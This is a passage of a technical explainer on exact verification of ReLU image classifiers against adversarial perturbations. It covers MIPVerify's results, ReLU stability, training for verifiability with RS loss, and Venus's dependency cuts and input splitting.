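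All five exact results are on MNIST, though some of the others came very close. Only one image remained undecided for the large convolutional network at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, 36 images remained undecided for one network and 31 for the other.

The residual network is the best-known entry because no complete verifier had handled anything near 100,000 ReLUs before. But it misclassifies 73% of the unperturbed test images, so each of those images is already a counterexample. Of the 2,707 images the network classifies correctly, MIPVerify proved 2,240 robust, found counterexamples for 436 and timed out on 31. The misclassified images probably explain the short mean time. If they took almost no time, the correctly classified ones averaged about 56 seconds.

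Every network in the table with more than 5,000 ReLUs came from convex training, which makes a network easier to verify as a side effect but lowers its accuracy. On MNIST the drop is small at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.4 the network misclassifies 26% of unperturbed digits.

### Why size predicts so little

The two small convolutional networks for MNIST at ε = 0.1 differ only in their training, but one took 3.5 seconds per image and the other took 136. Tjeng and colleagues attribute the difference to how many ReLUs remain unstable and how many labels can be ruled out before the search, both of which are determined for each image in the build stage. The table gives averages per image and the 95th percentile for the number of search nodes.

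| Network, training and ε | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Labels ruled out | Mean time | Nodes, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, convex, 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s | 0 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial, 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 s | 3,529 |
| 2 × 200, adversarial, 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s | 3 |
| 1 × 500, semidefinite, 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 0.0 | 312.4 s | 21,689 |
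| Large convolutional, convex, 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 s | 0 |
| Residual, convex, 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15.2 s | 3 |

About 98% of the residual network's ReLUs are stable, so the solver doesn't branch on them. The 1 × 500 network has about a hundredth as many ReLUs as the large convolutional network but nearly as many unstable ones.

Those two networks also show that the number of unstable ReLUs isn't enough to predict how long verification takes. Both had about 300, but one needed almost no search, while the 1 × 500 network timed out on one in six images. The build stage ruled out seven labels on average for the first network. It ruled out none for the 1 × 500 network, so Gurobi had to consider every wrong label for every image.

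MIPVerify settled most images without branching. The share was at least half for nine of the eleven networks and at least 95% for the large convex-trained network at ε = 0.1, as it was for the ablation's network. A typical image therefore takes little more time than computing its bounds, but a few need thousands of nodes, so few images take close to the mean time. On the 2 × 200 network, 95% of the images needed three nodes or fewer and the hardest needed 103,481, which Gurobi still finished within the limit. For the large convolutional network at ε = 0.1, the 46 seconds must be mostly build time.

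Some of the variation in verification time has no explanation yet. The small convex-trained MNIST networks averaged 121 unstable ReLUs at ε = 0.1 and 173 at ε = 0.4. They averaged the fewest at ε = 0.2, yet mean verification time peaked there.

Tjeng and colleagues think robust training produces stable ReLUs because a network whose neurons keep their state under small input changes responds to those changes more predictably. The neurons can still switch state between images, so the network can tell digits apart. This stability can be specific to one radius. In the small convex-trained network for ε = 0.1, the number of unstable ReLUs jumps once the allowed change exceeds 0.102. The 2 × 200 and 1 × 500 networks show no such jump.

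### Counterexamples that gradient attack missed

MIPVerify found a counterexample for every image on which PGD had found one, and on all eleven networks it found more. The gap looks small as a share of the test set, because the adversarial error includes images that the network misclassifies anyway. Leaving those out gives a better idea of how often PGD fails. These are the numbers for the small convex-trained MNIST networks, out of 10,000 images:

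| ε | Correctly classified images with a counterexample | Missed by PGD | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 249 | 27 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 645 | 114 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 1,439 | 309 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 2,285 | 976 | 43% |

PGD starts from a random allowed image, so it succeeds only if that starting point leads to a counterexample. When the nearest counterexample lies just inside the radius ε, few starting points lead to one. Tjeng and colleagues sorted the vulnerable images by their distance to the nearest counterexample and found that PGD almost always succeeded at short distances and failed much more often as the distance approached ε. They point out that someone could train a network whose counterexamples mostly lie close to ε, which would make it look robust to PGD. Their analysis used one random start per image, and an attacker who tried many starts would miss fewer vulnerable images.

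Stronger attacks come close to the true distance. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) ran seven attacks, including PGD and plain random noise, on about 2,250 images from each dataset and kept the closest counterexample any of them found. They compared its distance with the exact one from MIPVerify, using nine small networks per dataset. The attacks overestimated the distance by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. The full experiment took about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster, while a lighter version of the attacks took eight hours on a desktop and did about as well.

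An average error of 4% is consistent with the misses above. At ε = 0.1, an attack that finds counterexamples 4% too far away fails only on images whose nearest counterexample is between 0.096 and 0.1 away. The average may understate the attacks' error, though, because Marro and Lombardi left out the 12% of MNIST examples and 16% of CIFAR-10 examples for which MIPVerify didn't find the exact distance, and the error on those is unknown.

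### Against incomplete verifiers

MIPVerify also lowered the proved upper bound on adversarial error for every network that had a published one. The largest drop was from 41.98% to 24.19%, for the large convolutional network at ε = 0.3. The smallest was from 78.52% to 77.60%, for the residual network. Most of the earlier bounds came from the same relaxation that the networks' training had optimised, which is the ideal case for an incomplete verifier.

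The incomplete verifiers did worse on networks trained without robust training. In the comparison with Reluplex, which used two such MNIST networks, one with two hidden layers and one with three, they proved bounds of less than half the true distance. The gap was wider on the deeper network. Tjeng and colleagues averaged over 100 images and let every MIPVerify run finish.

But those networks have at most 60 hidden neurons, and MIPVerify's advantage can disappear on larger ones. For the 1 × 500 network, MIPVerify timed out on 372 images that Raghunathan and colleagues' incomplete verifier proved robust. Combining the two sets of proofs lowers the upper bound on the adversarial error from 30.81% to 27.09%.

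A better incomplete method later closed most of the remaining gap. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) introduced SDP-FO, which solves a semidefinite relaxation with gradient steps that take little computation. It proved 85.2% of 500 test images robust on the 1 × 500 network, compared with MIPVerify's 69.2% of the full test set. PGD found no adversarial example for 86.4% of the 500, so only about six images remained open. On a fully connected MNIST network with adversarial training, SDP-FO proved 79.2% robust at ε = 0.1, compared with a published 34.4% for the MILP approach. On one with ordinary training, at ε = 0.05, SDP-FO proved 28.0% and the MILP approach 6.0%. The MILP figures for these networks, which have only about 1,000 neurons, come from earlier publications. The images may therefore differ, but that can't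 explain differences this large.

The exact results in the main table depend heavily on which networks Tjeng and colleagues chose. For a network trained without verification in mind, a complete verifier with a time limit could prove much less than a good incomplete one.

### Setting small weights to zero

Many weights of the 1 × 500 network were close to zero and probably had little influence on its predictions, but each one still added a term to the MILP. Mixing very small and large coefficients can also cause numerical problems in a solver. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest weights in each layer to zero and scaled up the others to keep the sum of absolute weights the same.

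Removing 80% of the weights in the hidden layer and 25% in the output layer raised the test error only from 4.18% to 4.22%. Timeouts fell from 16.45% to 3.23%, and the mean time fell from 312 to 70 seconds. The pruned network's adversarial error is between 15.03% and 18.26%, a far better guarantee than the original's 30.81%.

Removing 90% of the hidden layer's weights reduced the timeouts to 0.79% and the mean time to 22 seconds. But the test error rose to 4.93%, and the adversarial error was now between 17.97% and 18.76%. The upper bound was slightly worse than before despite the fewer timeouts, most likely because the network had become less robust.

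A proof for the sparse network doesn't apply to the original one, but someone who is free to choose between them can use the sparse one. Tjeng and colleagues suggested going further and encouraging both sparse weights and stable ReLUs during training.

### Training networks for the verifier

Two of the three MIPVerify developers worked on that idea with others at MIT. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, started from adversarial training and added four steps:

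1. An $l_1$ penalty during training.
2. Setting all weights smaller than 0.001 to zero.
3. Replacing ReLUs that rarely change state. If fewer than 10% of the training images activate a ReLU, its output becomes 0. If fewer than 10% leave it inactive, its output becomes its input.
4. An additional penalty on unstable ReLUs, called RS loss, for "ReLU stability".

For a ReLU with bounds $l$ and $u$ on its pre-activation, RS loss is

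$$-\tanh(1 + u \cdot l).$$

The product $u \cdot l$ is negative exactly when the ReLU is unstable, because the bounds then have opposite signs. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The neuron $h_1$ of the small network, with bounds −1 and 2, would have a loss of $-\tanh(-1) \approx 0.76$. With bounds 1 and 3 it would be stable, and the loss would be $-\tanh(4)$, or almost −1. The number of unstable ReLUs would not work as a penalty, because it doesn't change when the weights change slightly, so training would have no gradient to follow.

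The curve is steepest where $u \cdot l = -1$ and nearly flat far from there. Training therefore puts the most pressure on ReLUs that are close to becoming stable and almost none on a ReLU with bounds −10 and 10.

Training needs new bounds at every step, and solving thousands of LPs each time would take far too long, so Xiao and colleagues used an improved form of interval arithmetic. For example, if an input $z$ is between 0 and 1, two neurons with pre-activations $z + 2$ and $-z + 2$ are both always active. Their outputs always sum to 4, but plain interval arithmetic puts the sum between 3 and 5. The improved version substitutes the formulas of always-active neurons before it computes the interval, so the two $z$ terms cancel. Interval arithmetic never classifies an unstable ReLU as stable, so the penalty applies to every unstable ReLU. It also applies to some stable ones, which restricts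 the network for no benefit.

They tested each step on the small convolutional network for MNIST at ε = 0.1, using MIPVerify with LP bounds and Gurobi 7.5.2 on eight cores. The time limit was 120 seconds per image, a tenth of the earlier limit. For adversarial training alone, they allowed an hour per image and tested only the first 100 images.

| Training | Unstable ReLUs | Proved robust | Undecided | Solve time | Build time |
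|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 1,518 | 19.00% | 77.00% | 2,970 s | 651 s |
| + $l_1$ penalty | 505 | 82.17% | 13.81% | 22.0 s | 79.1 s |
| + small weights set to zero | 503 | 89.13% | 5.80% | 11.7 s | 19.3 s |
| + rarely switching ReLUs replaced | 278 | 91.58% | 2.87% | 6.4 s | 9.6 s |
| + RS loss | 101 | 94.33% | 0.05% | 0.5 s | 5.0 s |

The first row shows how much the $l_1$ penalty helped in verifying the adversarially trained networks in the main table. Without the penalty, a network of the same shape was practically infeasible to verify. The penalty made the biggest difference of all, and it is a standard technique that barely reduces accuracy.

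Xiao and colleagues report that RS loss makes the solve stage of verification 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST. With the build stage included, verification is 2.4 to 3 times faster. A stronger penalty cut the solve time by a factor of 65 but lowered test accuracy by one percentage point.

They then trained networks for five combinations of dataset and radius. The last two columns give the main table's best result for convex training, restated as accuracy.

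| Dataset and ε | Test accuracy, with RS loss | Proved robust | Undecided | Test accuracy, convex training | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.05% | 98.81% | 97.26% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.10% | 89.79% | 0.19% | 95.77% | 89.32% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.33% | 80.68% | 1.02% | 88.84% | 75.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 61.12% | 45.93% | 1.86% | 60.86% | 49.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.45% | 20.27% | 2.47% | 27.07% | 22.40% |

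The comparison is rough, since some of the convex-trained networks are larger and had the longer time limit. Still, RS loss did clearly better on MNIST at ε = 0.3, with more proofs and 97% accuracy instead of 89%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it gave slightly fewer proofs but much higher accuracy. Neither approach was the best available. Xiao and colleagues cite Mirman and colleagues, who trained networks for an incomplete verifier and proved robustness for 82.0% of 500 MNIST images at ε = 0.3 and 35.2% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at just under 8/255.

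RS loss produced its largest gain at 8/255, but this gain is also the most ambiguous. It raised the share of images that MIPVerify proved robust from 7.09% to 20.27%, while test accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. Without RS loss, MIPVerify timed out on 26% of the images and PGD attacks failed on 31.28%, so the true robust share lies between 7.09% and 31.28%. With RS loss, it lies between 20.27% and 22.74%. RS loss may therefore have made the network less robust while making more of its robustness provable.

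Xiao and colleagues also trained the large convolutional network, using plain interval arithmetic to save memory. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, MIPVerify decided all of the first 1,000 images and proved 95.60% robust. Little search remained, so most of the time went to computing the bounds in the build stage. That stage took 157 seconds, while the solve stage averaged 0.27 seconds. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the build stage took 402 seconds.

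### Objections and successors

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) objects that such training changes the network, so the proofs do not apply to the original. This matters more to someone who has to verify a network already in use than to someone training a new one, who can accept or reject the loss of accuracy.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues object in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) that RS loss relies on bounds for one radius, so a network can become hard to verify when the radius changes. The jump at 0.102 in the convex-trained network is the same kind of problem. Their method needs no bounds. During training, it searches for a perturbed copy of each image that changes the neurons' behaviour as much as possible, and penalises the difference. They report that their networks can be verified up to 450% faster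 than networks trained with other methods, and remain easy to verify at several radii.

RS loss is still a common baseline. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) compares a method that uses RS loss with one that penalizes unstable ReLUs differently. The second method had higher verified accuracy in two of three comparisons and much lower accuracy in the third.

The idea has also spread to problems where a MILP solver is harder to replace. Engineers sometimes train a ReLU network to imitate a slow simulation and then embed it in a larger optimisation problem. The solver then has to find the best solution, not just rule out a bad one. In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Tsay (2026) added training penalties on unstable neurons, wide bounds and the gap between the LP relaxation and the network's true output. These penalties cut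 solve times by up to four orders of magnitude, with competitive accuracy.

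## How Venus finds and uses dependencies between ReLUs

Xiao and colleagues changed the training so that fewer ReLUs would be unstable. Venus, from the group that built NSVerify, takes the network as it is and looks for dependencies between the ReLUs that remain unstable. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020) describe these in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*. A dependency exists when fixing the state of one ReLU leaves another with only one possible state. Venus finds dependencies while Gurobi is searching and passes them to Gurobi as cuts, which reduce the number of combinations it has to consider but not the number of binary variables.

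### Four kinds of dependency

A dependency links a state of one unstable ReLU, A, to a state of another, B. It holds if every allowed input that puts A in the first state also puts B in the second. Each ReLU has two states, so there are four kinds of dependency, and each rules out one combination of states. The last column gives the matching constraint on the binary variables, where 1 means active.

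| Dependency | Combination ruled out | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| If A is inactive, B is inactive | A inactive, B active | $a_B \le a_A$ |
| If A is inactive, B is active | both inactive | $a_A + a_B \ge 1$ |
| If A is active, B is inactive | both active | $a_A + a_B \le 1$ |
| If A is active, B is active | A active, B inactive | $a_A \le a_B$ |

Every dependency also works in reverse. If A and B can't both be inactive, then an inactive B forces A to be active.

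Venus records a dependency only when fixing A's state also fixes B's. If switching A off narrows B's range but leaves B unstable, Venus records nothing. *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) instead estimates what fraction of B's relaxation error disappears when the verifier splits A.

### Two ReLUs in consecutive layers

Suppose A's output is at most $u_A$ and enters B's weighted sum with weight $w$, and interval arithmetic bounds B's pre-activation between $l_B$ and $u_B$. An inactive A outputs 0, so its term drops out of the sum. Botoeva and colleagues therefore subtract that term from B's bounds:

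- An inactive A forces B to be inactive if $u_B - w\,u_A \le 0$.
- An inactive A forces B to be active if $l_B - w\,u_A \ge 0$.

The upper bound $u_B$ adds up the largest contribution of each input. If $w$ is positive, A's largest contribution is $w\,u_A$, and subtracting it leaves B's upper bound with A switched off. If $w$ is negative, A's largest contribution is 0, and subtracting $w\,u_A$ raises the bound, so an unstable B can't pass the test by mistake. The same argument works for the lower bound with the signs of $w$ swapped.

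The Venus paper uses the same small network as the worked example. The output of $h_2$ is at most 1 and enters $g_1$ with weight −1, and the pre-activation of $g_1$ has bounds −1 and 2. The second test gives $-1 - (-1)(1) = 0$, so when $h_2$ is inactive, the lower bound on the pre-activation of $g_1$ rises from −1 to 0 and $g_1$ is active. The caption of the paper's figure lists $g_1$ as inactive, but the calculation in the paper's text agrees with the one here.

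If A is active, this test can't fix B's state, because A's output can still be anything from 0 to $u_A$ and B's interval stays the same. An active ReLU can nevertheless force the state of one in the next layer in ways that interval arithmetic can't detect. Suppose two ReLUs, A and C, receive $t$ and $-t$, and B receives A's output minus C's. B's pre-activation is then $t$, so B is active whenever A is. Botoeva and colleagues state that an active ReLU never forces the state of one in the next layer, but this is true only of the dependencies that interval arithmetic can detect.

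The published test also has a flaw at exactly zero, which shows up in the small network. The neuron $h_1$ outputs at most 2 and enters $g_1$ with weight 1, so the first test gives $2 - 2 = 0$, and an inactive $h_1$ forces $g_1$ to be inactive. This dependency is harmless on its own because when $h_1$ is inactive, the pre-activation of $g_1$ is exactly 0, and the MILP accepts either state.

Combined with the dependency on $h_2$, however, it removes real inputs from the MILP, which could lead to a false proof. At $p = 0.5, q = -1$, for example, both $h_1$ and $h_2$ are inactive, so $g_1$ would have to be active and inactive at once. Requiring a result strictly below zero in the first test fixes this, because a ReLU with a pre-activation of zero then always counts as active. *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio,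 2021) defines the two states this way. The conflict arises only if B's pre-activation is exactly zero whenever both earlier ReLUs are inactive. A trained bias almost always prevents that, so the flaw probably had no effect on Venus's published results.

The subtraction is also safe only when the bounds come from plain interval arithmetic. Let $t$ run from −1 to 1, and let B's pre-activation now be A's output plus C's, minus 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives B an upper bound of 1.5, and subtracting A's maximum of 1 leaves 0.5, so the test correctly finds no dependency. But A and C are never both positive, so B's true maximum is 0.5. A tighter bounding method might find that value, and subtracting 1 would then give −0.5. The test would wrongly report that an inactive A forces B to be inactive, although at $t = -1$ A is inactive and B's pre-activation is 0.5.

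Botoeva and colleagues recommend combining the test with symbolic interval propagation, which carries formulas instead of plain numbers from layer to layer and gives tighter bounds. An implementation can avoid the problem by setting A's output to 0 and recomputing B's bounds, rather than subtracting from the bounds it already has.

### Two ReLUs in the same layer

Two ReLUs A and B in the same layer share their inputs, though neither feeds into the other. Each possible set of inputs gives a point whose horizontal coordinate is A's pre-activation and whose vertical coordinate is B's. The four quadrants are the four combinations of active and inactive states, and a dependency holds if one quadrant contains no points.

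Venus finds where the set of points crosses the axes by computing the range of A's pre-activation when B's is 0, and the range of B's when A's is 0.

| Dependency | A's pre-activation when B's is 0 | B's pre-activation when A's is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| If A is inactive, B is inactive | always positive | always negative |
| If A is inactive, B is active | always positive | always positive |
| If A is active, B is inactive | always negative | always negative |
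| If A is active, B is active | always negative | always positive |

The test is sound because the possible pairs of pre-activation values form a convex region. Interval arithmetic lets the previous layer's outputs vary independently within a box, and both pre-activations are linear in those outputs. Both ReLUs are unstable, so the region crosses both axes.

For the first row, suppose that some point in the region has A inactive and B active, which puts it in the upper left quadrant. The region also contains a point where A's pre-activation is 0, and by the condition B's is negative there. The line segment between the two points lies inside the region. It starts above the horizontal axis and ends below it, so it crosses the axis to the left of the origin. At the crossing, B's pre-activation is 0 and A's is negative, which contradicts the condition. The other three rows follow in the same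 way.

If $p + q = 0$ in the small network, then $q = -p$ and the pre-activation of $h_2$ is $-2p$, which ranges from −2 to 0. If $-p + q = 0$, then $q = p$ and the pre-activation of $h_1$ is $2p$, which ranges from 0 to 2. The first row requires one range to be strictly positive and the other strictly negative, but both include 0, at $p = 0$, so the test fails. If $p$ is limited to values from 0.1 to 1, the range becomes 0.2 to 2 for $h_1$ and −2 to −0.2 for $h_2$. The test then succeeds, and an inactive $h_1$ forces $h_2$ to be inactive.

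That dependency is true even when $p$ can be 0, because $-p + q$ is never larger than $p + q$. The strict test misses it, but a looser test that accepted zeros would find false dependencies elsewhere. For example, for the ReLUs that receive $t$ and $-t$, each pre-activation is 0 exactly when the other is, so all four rows would apply at once. The first row would be wrong, because at $t = -1$ A is inactive and C is active.

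### Why Venus skips layers that are further apart

Venus tests for dependencies only between ReLUs in the same layer or in consecutive layers, because a ReLU in the first layer can affect the third only through the second. Suppose A, B and C are ReLUs in the first, second and third layers. If an inactive A forces B to be inactive, and an inactive B forces C to be active, then any combination of states that satisfies both dependencies also satisfies the one from A to C. A separate constraint for that dependency would not rule out any more combinations.

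This covers every dependency that runs through a chain of single ReLUs. Botoeva and colleagues state, without a proof, that it covers every dependency between distant layers, but it can miss cases where A affects C through several ReLUs at once without fixing the state of any of them. Suppose two ReLUs in the middle layer can each output up to 1.5, but only up to 0.5 if A is inactive, and stay unstable either way. C receives their sum minus 2. The upper bound on this input is 1 in general and −1 when A is inactive, so C must be inactive whenever A is. No chain of shorter dependencies rules out the combination in which A is inactive and the other three are active. Missing such a dependency can make the search longer but can't make the answer wrong.

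### From a dependency to a cut

The binary variables of $h_2$ and $g_1$ are $a_2$ and $a_3$, so the dependency between them becomes the cut

$$1 - a_3 \le a_2.$$

If $a_2 = 0$, then $a_3$ has to be 1. If $a_2 = 1$, the cut excludes nothing.

The cut also tightens the relaxation. After Gurobi sets $a_2 = 0$, the MILP's constraints for $g_1$ still use the old bounds of −1 and 2, so the relaxation allows outputs above the true one. The cut sets $a_3$ to 1, and the constraint $g_1 \le h_1 - h_2 + (1 - a_3)$ then forces $g_1$ to equal its pre-activation, so Gurobi gets the exact value of $g_1$ without splitting on it.

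Many dependencies hold only after Gurobi has fixed other ReLUs. Suppose the input to ReLU B is the sum of the outputs of ReLUs A, C and D, minus 1.5, and each output is between 0 and 1. The upper bound on B's input is 1.5. If A is inactive, the bound falls only to 0.5, so A's state does not determine B's. But if Gurobi has already fixed C as inactive, the bound is 0.5 to begin with, and an inactive A lowers it to −0.5, which forces B to be inactive in that branch.

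The cut $a_B \le a_A$ would be wrong in the rest of the search. If C and D both output 1 and A is inactive, B's pre-activation is 0.5 and B is active, which the cut would forbid. A reply on the support forum of Gurobi warns that the solver may return an incorrect solution if a user's cuts remove valid whole-number solutions. Venus avoids this by adding a term for C:

$$a_B \le a_A + a_C.$$

In general, let $I$ be the set of ReLUs that Gurobi has fixed as inactive and $J$ the set it has fixed as active. The cut is then

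$$a_B \le a_A + \sum_{i \in I} a_i + \sum_{j \in J} (1 - a_j).$$

The added terms are all 0 in the current branch and everything below it. Any combination of states outside that branch differs from it in at least one fixed ReLU, so at least one added term is 1. This makes the right side at least 1, so the cut excludes nothing. For the other kinds of dependency, $1 - a_A$ replaces $a_A$ if the dependency applies when A is active, and $1 - a_B$ replaces $a_B$ if it forces B to be active.

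The two sums include every ReLU that Gurobi has fixed so far, whether or not it matters to the dependency. A cut that Venus finds 40 splits deep has 40 extra terms and applies only in a tiny part of the search. Leaving out the irrelevant terms would keep the cut valid and make it apply more widely. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* similarly proves, for its own cuts, that a cut on a set of ReLU states implies the cut on any larger set containing those states.

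### What happens in a callback

Gurobi lets users run their own code, called a callback, at certain points in its search. In the callbacks it uses for dependency analysis, Venus takes these steps:

1. It reads which ReLU states Gurobi has fixed.
2. It sets the output of every ReLU fixed as inactive to 0 and recomputes the bounds of the ReLUs that are still unstable.
3. It tests pairs of unstable ReLUs in the same layer and in consecutive layers.
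4. It adds a cut for each dependency it finds.

Venus would find fewer dependencies if it looked for them only once, before the search. At that stage most of the ReLUs are unstable, and fixing the state of one alone rarely determines the state of another, as with the three inputs of B above.

A network with $k$ layers of at most $s$ neurons has on the order of $k \cdot s^2$ pairs to test, and Botoeva and colleagues give this as the running time. Two layers of 512 unstable ReLUs would have 262,144 pairs between them. The running time assumes that each test takes a single step, which is right for consecutive layers once the bounds are known, but a same-layer test must go through all the inputs that the two ReLUs share. Kouvaros and Lomuscio allow time up to order $s^2$ for each dependency, which makes the total $k \cdot s^4$.

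### Why the savings do not multiply

One dependency rules out a quarter of all combinations of states. Ten dependencies leave $(3/4)^{10}$ of the combinations, or about 6%, only if the dependencies are independent of each other.

In the small network with $p$ between 0.1 and 1, the three unstable ReLUs have eight combinations. "If $h_1$ is inactive, $h_2$ is inactive" rules out two, and "if $h_2$ is inactive, $g_1$ is active" rules out two others. This leaves four, whereas multiplying eight by 3/4 for each dependency would give 4.5. The two dependencies also imply a third, "if $h_1$ is inactive, $g_1$ is active", which rules out no more combinations. Long chains contain many such implied dependencies, so counting dependencies can greatly overstate how many combinations they rule out.

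Ruling out combinations also doesn't always save work, because Gurobi discards many of them at once whenever it closes a branch. In the worked example, Gurobi never split on $g_1$, so the dependency between $h_2$ and $g_1$ would have saved no LPs. Venus also relies on Gurobi to choose the next ReLU to split and to use the cuts. Kouvaros and Lomuscio later aimed to reduce this reliance.

### Ideal cuts, and how often to add any

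Venus also adds "ideal cuts", which tighten the relaxation of a single ReLU. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) introduced them. The big-M encoding uses only the value of the weighted sum, not the individual inputs. In one of the paper's examples, a ReLU receives $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$, with both inputs between 0 and 1. At $x_1 = 1, x_2 = 0$ it should output 0, but the relaxation allows 0.25 by setting the binary variable $a$ to 1/2. The ideal cut $y \le x_2 - 0.5a$ rules this out. It is valid because an active ReLU outputs at most $x_2 - 0.5$, since $x_1$ is at most 1, and an inactive one outputs 0. Each subset of the inputs gives one such cut, and together the cuts give the tightest relaxation possible for one ReLU whose inputs vary independently. A ReLU with 512 inputs has $2^{512}$ of them, too many to write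 down. But finding the one that the current LP solution violates most takes a single pass over the inputs, because the choice for each input doesn't affect the others.

Anderson and colleagues tried these cuts on a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, with 100 queries, Gurobi 7.5.2 on one thread and a limit of 30 minutes. With Gurobi's own cuts, the big-M encoding averaged 1,233 seconds and timed out on 79 queries. With ideal cuts in place of Gurobi's, the average fell to 174 seconds. On a network of the same shape trained with an $l_1$ penalty, it fell from 435 seconds to 9. (These are geometric means, which give less weight to the slowest queries.)

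Both kinds of cut take time to find, and every cut Gurobi keeps makes the later LPs larger, so Venus adds them in only a small fraction of callbacks. Botoeva and colleagues ran Venus on 100 MNIST images with different frequencies for the dependency analysis. It was fastest at frequencies between 0.00014 and 0.00025, or roughly one callback in 4,000 to 7,000. At that rate, a search with only 1,000 callbacks would usually finish before Venus had added any cuts, so the dependencies can matter only for queries that need a long search. The best frequency probably differs between networks, since it depends on how long an LP takes compared with a round of pair tests.

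Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, found a way to get some of the benefit of ideal cuts without callbacks. Two of them, Jan Kronqvist and Ruth Misener, had worked on Venus. The method divides each ReLU's inputs into a few groups and builds the tightest relaxation for the groups' sums instead of the separate inputs. With a single group this is the big-M encoding, and with one group per input it is as tight as all the ideal cuts together. On a convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.05, two groups per ReLU solved 92 queries within an hour, compared with 82 for big-M. On the queries that big-M and the encodings with two and four groups all solved, the average time fell from 199 seconds to 27.

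Tsay and colleagues also added ideal cuts to the big-M encoding at various frequencies, on fully connected networks with limits on the total pixel change. The cuts helped at some frequencies, but even at the best frequency they did worse than grouping the inputs.

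## How Venus splits the input, and what it solved

Dependencies and cuts shorten Gurobi's search within a single MILP. Venus can also split the set of allowed inputs into boxes before Gurobi starts, which divides a query into several smaller ones. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, so fewer ReLUs are unstable and each MILP needs fewer binary variables.

### Bounds that carry formulas

Venus computes its bounds with symbolic interval propagation, following Neurify, a complete verifier from Columbia University. Each neuron gets two linear formulas in the network's inputs, one that never exceeds its value and one that is never below it. A stable ReLU passes its formulas on or outputs 0. For an unstable ReLU with pre-activation $x$, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, use two parallel lines:

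$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,x \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(x-l).$$

In the small network, this gives upper bounds of $\tfrac{2}{3}(p+q+1)$ for $h_1$ and $\tfrac{1}{3}(-p+q+2)$ for $h_2$. Their sum is $\tfrac{p}{3}+q+\tfrac{4}{3}$, which is at most 8/3. The LP gave the same upper bound for $g_2$, and interval arithmetic gave 3. The lower formulas add up to $\tfrac{p}{3}+q$, which can be as low as −1, although $g_2$ is never negative and interval arithmetic shows this. Liu and colleagues also point out that the symbolic bounds don't always lie inside the simpler ones, so it makes sense to compute both and keep the tighter one.

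### Which input to halve

To choose a split, Venus tries every input dimension in turn. It cuts the dimension's range in half, computes bounds for both halves, and records the share of the network's ReLUs that are stable in each. It then splits along the dimension with the highest share, averaged over the two halves.

The small network has two inputs, so there are two candidates. With interval arithmetic, the pre-activation bounds are:

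| Part of the input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ from 0 to 0.5 | [−1, 1.5] | [−1.5, 1] | [−1, 1.5] | [0, 2.5] | 1/4 |
| $p$ from 0.5 to 1 | [−0.5, 2] | [−2, 0.5] | [−0.5, 2] | [0, 2.5] | 1/4 |
| $q$ from −1 to 0 | [−1, 1] | [−2, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 3/4 |
| $q$ from 0 to 1 | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 2] | [0, 3] | 1/2 |

Halving the range of $p$ stabilises no ReLUs. Halving the range of $q$ raises the average share of stable ReLUs from 1/4 to 5/8, so Venus would split on $q$. The two new MILPs have one and two binary variables, which gives six combinations of states in total, compared with eight before the split.

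The average doesn't measure how evenly a split divides the work, which matters when several processors share it. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, compare a split whose halves take 10 and 300 seconds with one whose halves take 150 and 160. The total work is the same, but with two processors the second split finishes in about half the time.

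### When to stop splitting

Every split also adds a MILP to solve. Venus weighs the gain in stability against the depth of the split with a score. Let $r(P)$ be the stable share for the original query, $r(p)$ the share for a sub-problem, and $d$ the sub-problem's depth, counting the original query as depth 1. Botoeva and colleagues define

$$\text{score}(p, d) = \frac{r(p) - r(P)}{d^{1/m}}.$$

Venus splits a sub-problem only if the average score of its two halves is higher than its own score. Increasing the user-set parameter $m$ reduces the effect of depth on this decision.

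The original query always scores 0, so any gain justifies the first split. In the small network, the half with $q$ from 0 to 1 has a stable share of 1/2. The best split of this half is on $p$, which raises the average share to 5/8. With $m = 1$, the score is 0.125 both before the split (0.25/2) and after it (0.375/3), so Venus would stop splitting. With $m = 4$, the score rises from 0.21 to 0.28, so Venus would continue.

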